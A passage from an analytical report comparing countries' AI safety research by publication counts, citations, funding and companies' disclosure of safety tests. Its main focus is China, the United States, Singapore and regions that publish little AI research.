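Two of the groups are hard to assign to a single country. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but researchers based in the United States did the safety work that put its Responsible AI team on the list, so Concordia AI left the team off its map of groups in China. Microsoft Research Asia qualified as a Chinese group, although an American company owns it. ETO could credit papers from either group to China or the United States.

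Concordia AI also looked for signs of quality. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that the groups' future safety research will be good, but calls the measures incomplete and slow to change. They mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects, so a very capable researcher who won a prize for computer vision may still be new to safety.

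### Other regions and joint research

No African or Latin American country appears in either of ETO's safety rankings, so each country in those regions has at most 931 safety articles over six years and at most 99 top-cited ones. A region's total could be larger. In South-East Asia, only Singapore appears in either ranking. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of Singapore's 165 top-cited articles, so the country's high position depends heavily on one institution.

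These regions also publish little other AI research. According to Dimensions, Africa, South America and most Asian countries contribute less than 5% of core AI research. Their absence from ETO's rankings therefore doesn't show that their researchers care less about safety. A country with 1% of AI research and an index of 1 would have about 560 safety articles, too few to make the list. Incomplete affiliation data may also hide some research, especially from Africa, where OpenAlex's records have more gaps.

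Low totals in some countries affect what gets studied, because tests written in only a few countries may miss failures that appear only in other languages or settings. Shrestha and colleagues raise a similar concern about methods of measuring bias. Concordia AI's survey includes several projects that looked beyond English. In one, a Tianjin University group tested whether researchers can control how well a model's values carry over between languages.

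ETO's rankings also don't show how many papers were written jointly by researchers in different countries. Full counting gives each country a credit for a joint paper, so the combined 18,601 credits for the United States and China include their joint papers twice.

The ten leading countries have credits equal to 56% of all safety articles, while the ten leading countries for top-cited articles have credits equal to about 73% of those. Joint research could explain the difference, because international papers may be more likely to attract citations and each would count for two or more countries. The difference could also arise because well-known articles have better records, or because influential research is concentrated in a few places.

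Individual cases show that such collaboration exists. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes an international team, including a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that studied the risks of using language-model agents in science. People from the two countries also worked on two standards for testing the security of generative AI and language models, released in April 2024, though neither would count as a joint paper. Ant Group employees wrote most of one standard, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu and Tencent were among those who wrote or reviewed the two.

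### Papers as a measure of national commitment

A country's position in these rankings doesn't necessarily show how seriously it takes AI risk. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses a similar measure for AI as a whole, treating a country's share of publications as research dominance. It argues that China's large share enables it to shape future innovation and standards, but acknowledges that publication volume doesn't measure quality or impact.

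Counting papers has some advantages as a way to compare countries. A paper takes months of skilled work, so it is better evidence of research than a speech or a signature. Counts also apply one rule to every country, and anyone can check the papers behind them. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement that called for more research on frontier AI safety, but the signature alone doesn't show whether that research followed. Concordia AI's list of papers is evidence that some did.

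ETO's warning that publications are an incomplete indicator applies especially to countries, because professors, companies and funders choose research topics, often for reasons unrelated to national policy. The American total includes papers by Google and Microsoft, by academics with foundation grants, and by people who study the reliability of medical software, so it doesn't show what the American government thinks about AI risk.

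Which country leads also depends on the measure. The United States leads by volume and specialisation, India by growth, and Australia by the proportion of its articles that are top-cited. People can cite correct figures from the same data to argue either that China neglects safety (an index of 0.5) or that it does not (growth of 365%).

#### Money

Funding is split much less evenly between China and the West than papers are. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety, and says independent safety work in China has basically no money. China's charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Chinese donors mostly support established causes such as health and education. Chinese law places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, and foreign nonprofits must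 register an office or work through an approved partner.

ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to AI safety research in China is a shortage of money and jobs. A graduate who worries about AI risk has few options beyond an underfunded doctorate or a handful of positions, and usually has to find other work. ChinaTalk also disputes the claims that Chinese people are naturally less worried about AI and that China has been won over to safety.

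This fits the finding that universities host most of China's key safety groups. It also suggests that a paper count may make China's safety field look stronger than it is, because academics can keep publishing on safety even where hardly any independent organisations exist to employ their students. But philanthropy is a poor measure of China's total spending on safety, because the state funds universities and institutions such as Shanghai AI Lab, whose safety budgets don't appear in charity statistics.

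#### Testing and disclosure

Countries can also be compared by how often their companies publish safety tests of their own models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese companies, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the time of release. SemiAnalysis counted many kinds of tests, including those for toxicity, privacy and dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model for safety.

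The number of safety papers from China is growing, but a university group can publish a good test for dangerous behaviour without any company reporting its results on that test. According to the Indian Express, China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, so developers have no general duty to assess a model according to its capabilities or to publish the assessment.

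SemiAnalysis gave no comparable total for the United States, so its figures don't show that Chinese companies do worse than American ones. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major releases, but their percentage might also be low if every small or experimental model were counted. Chinese companies may also have run tests they kept private.

Government work can be just as hard to see in the rankings. Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical safety staff than any other organisation on the 2025 list of safety employers, yet the country's index is about 1, which would suggest an average interest in the subject.
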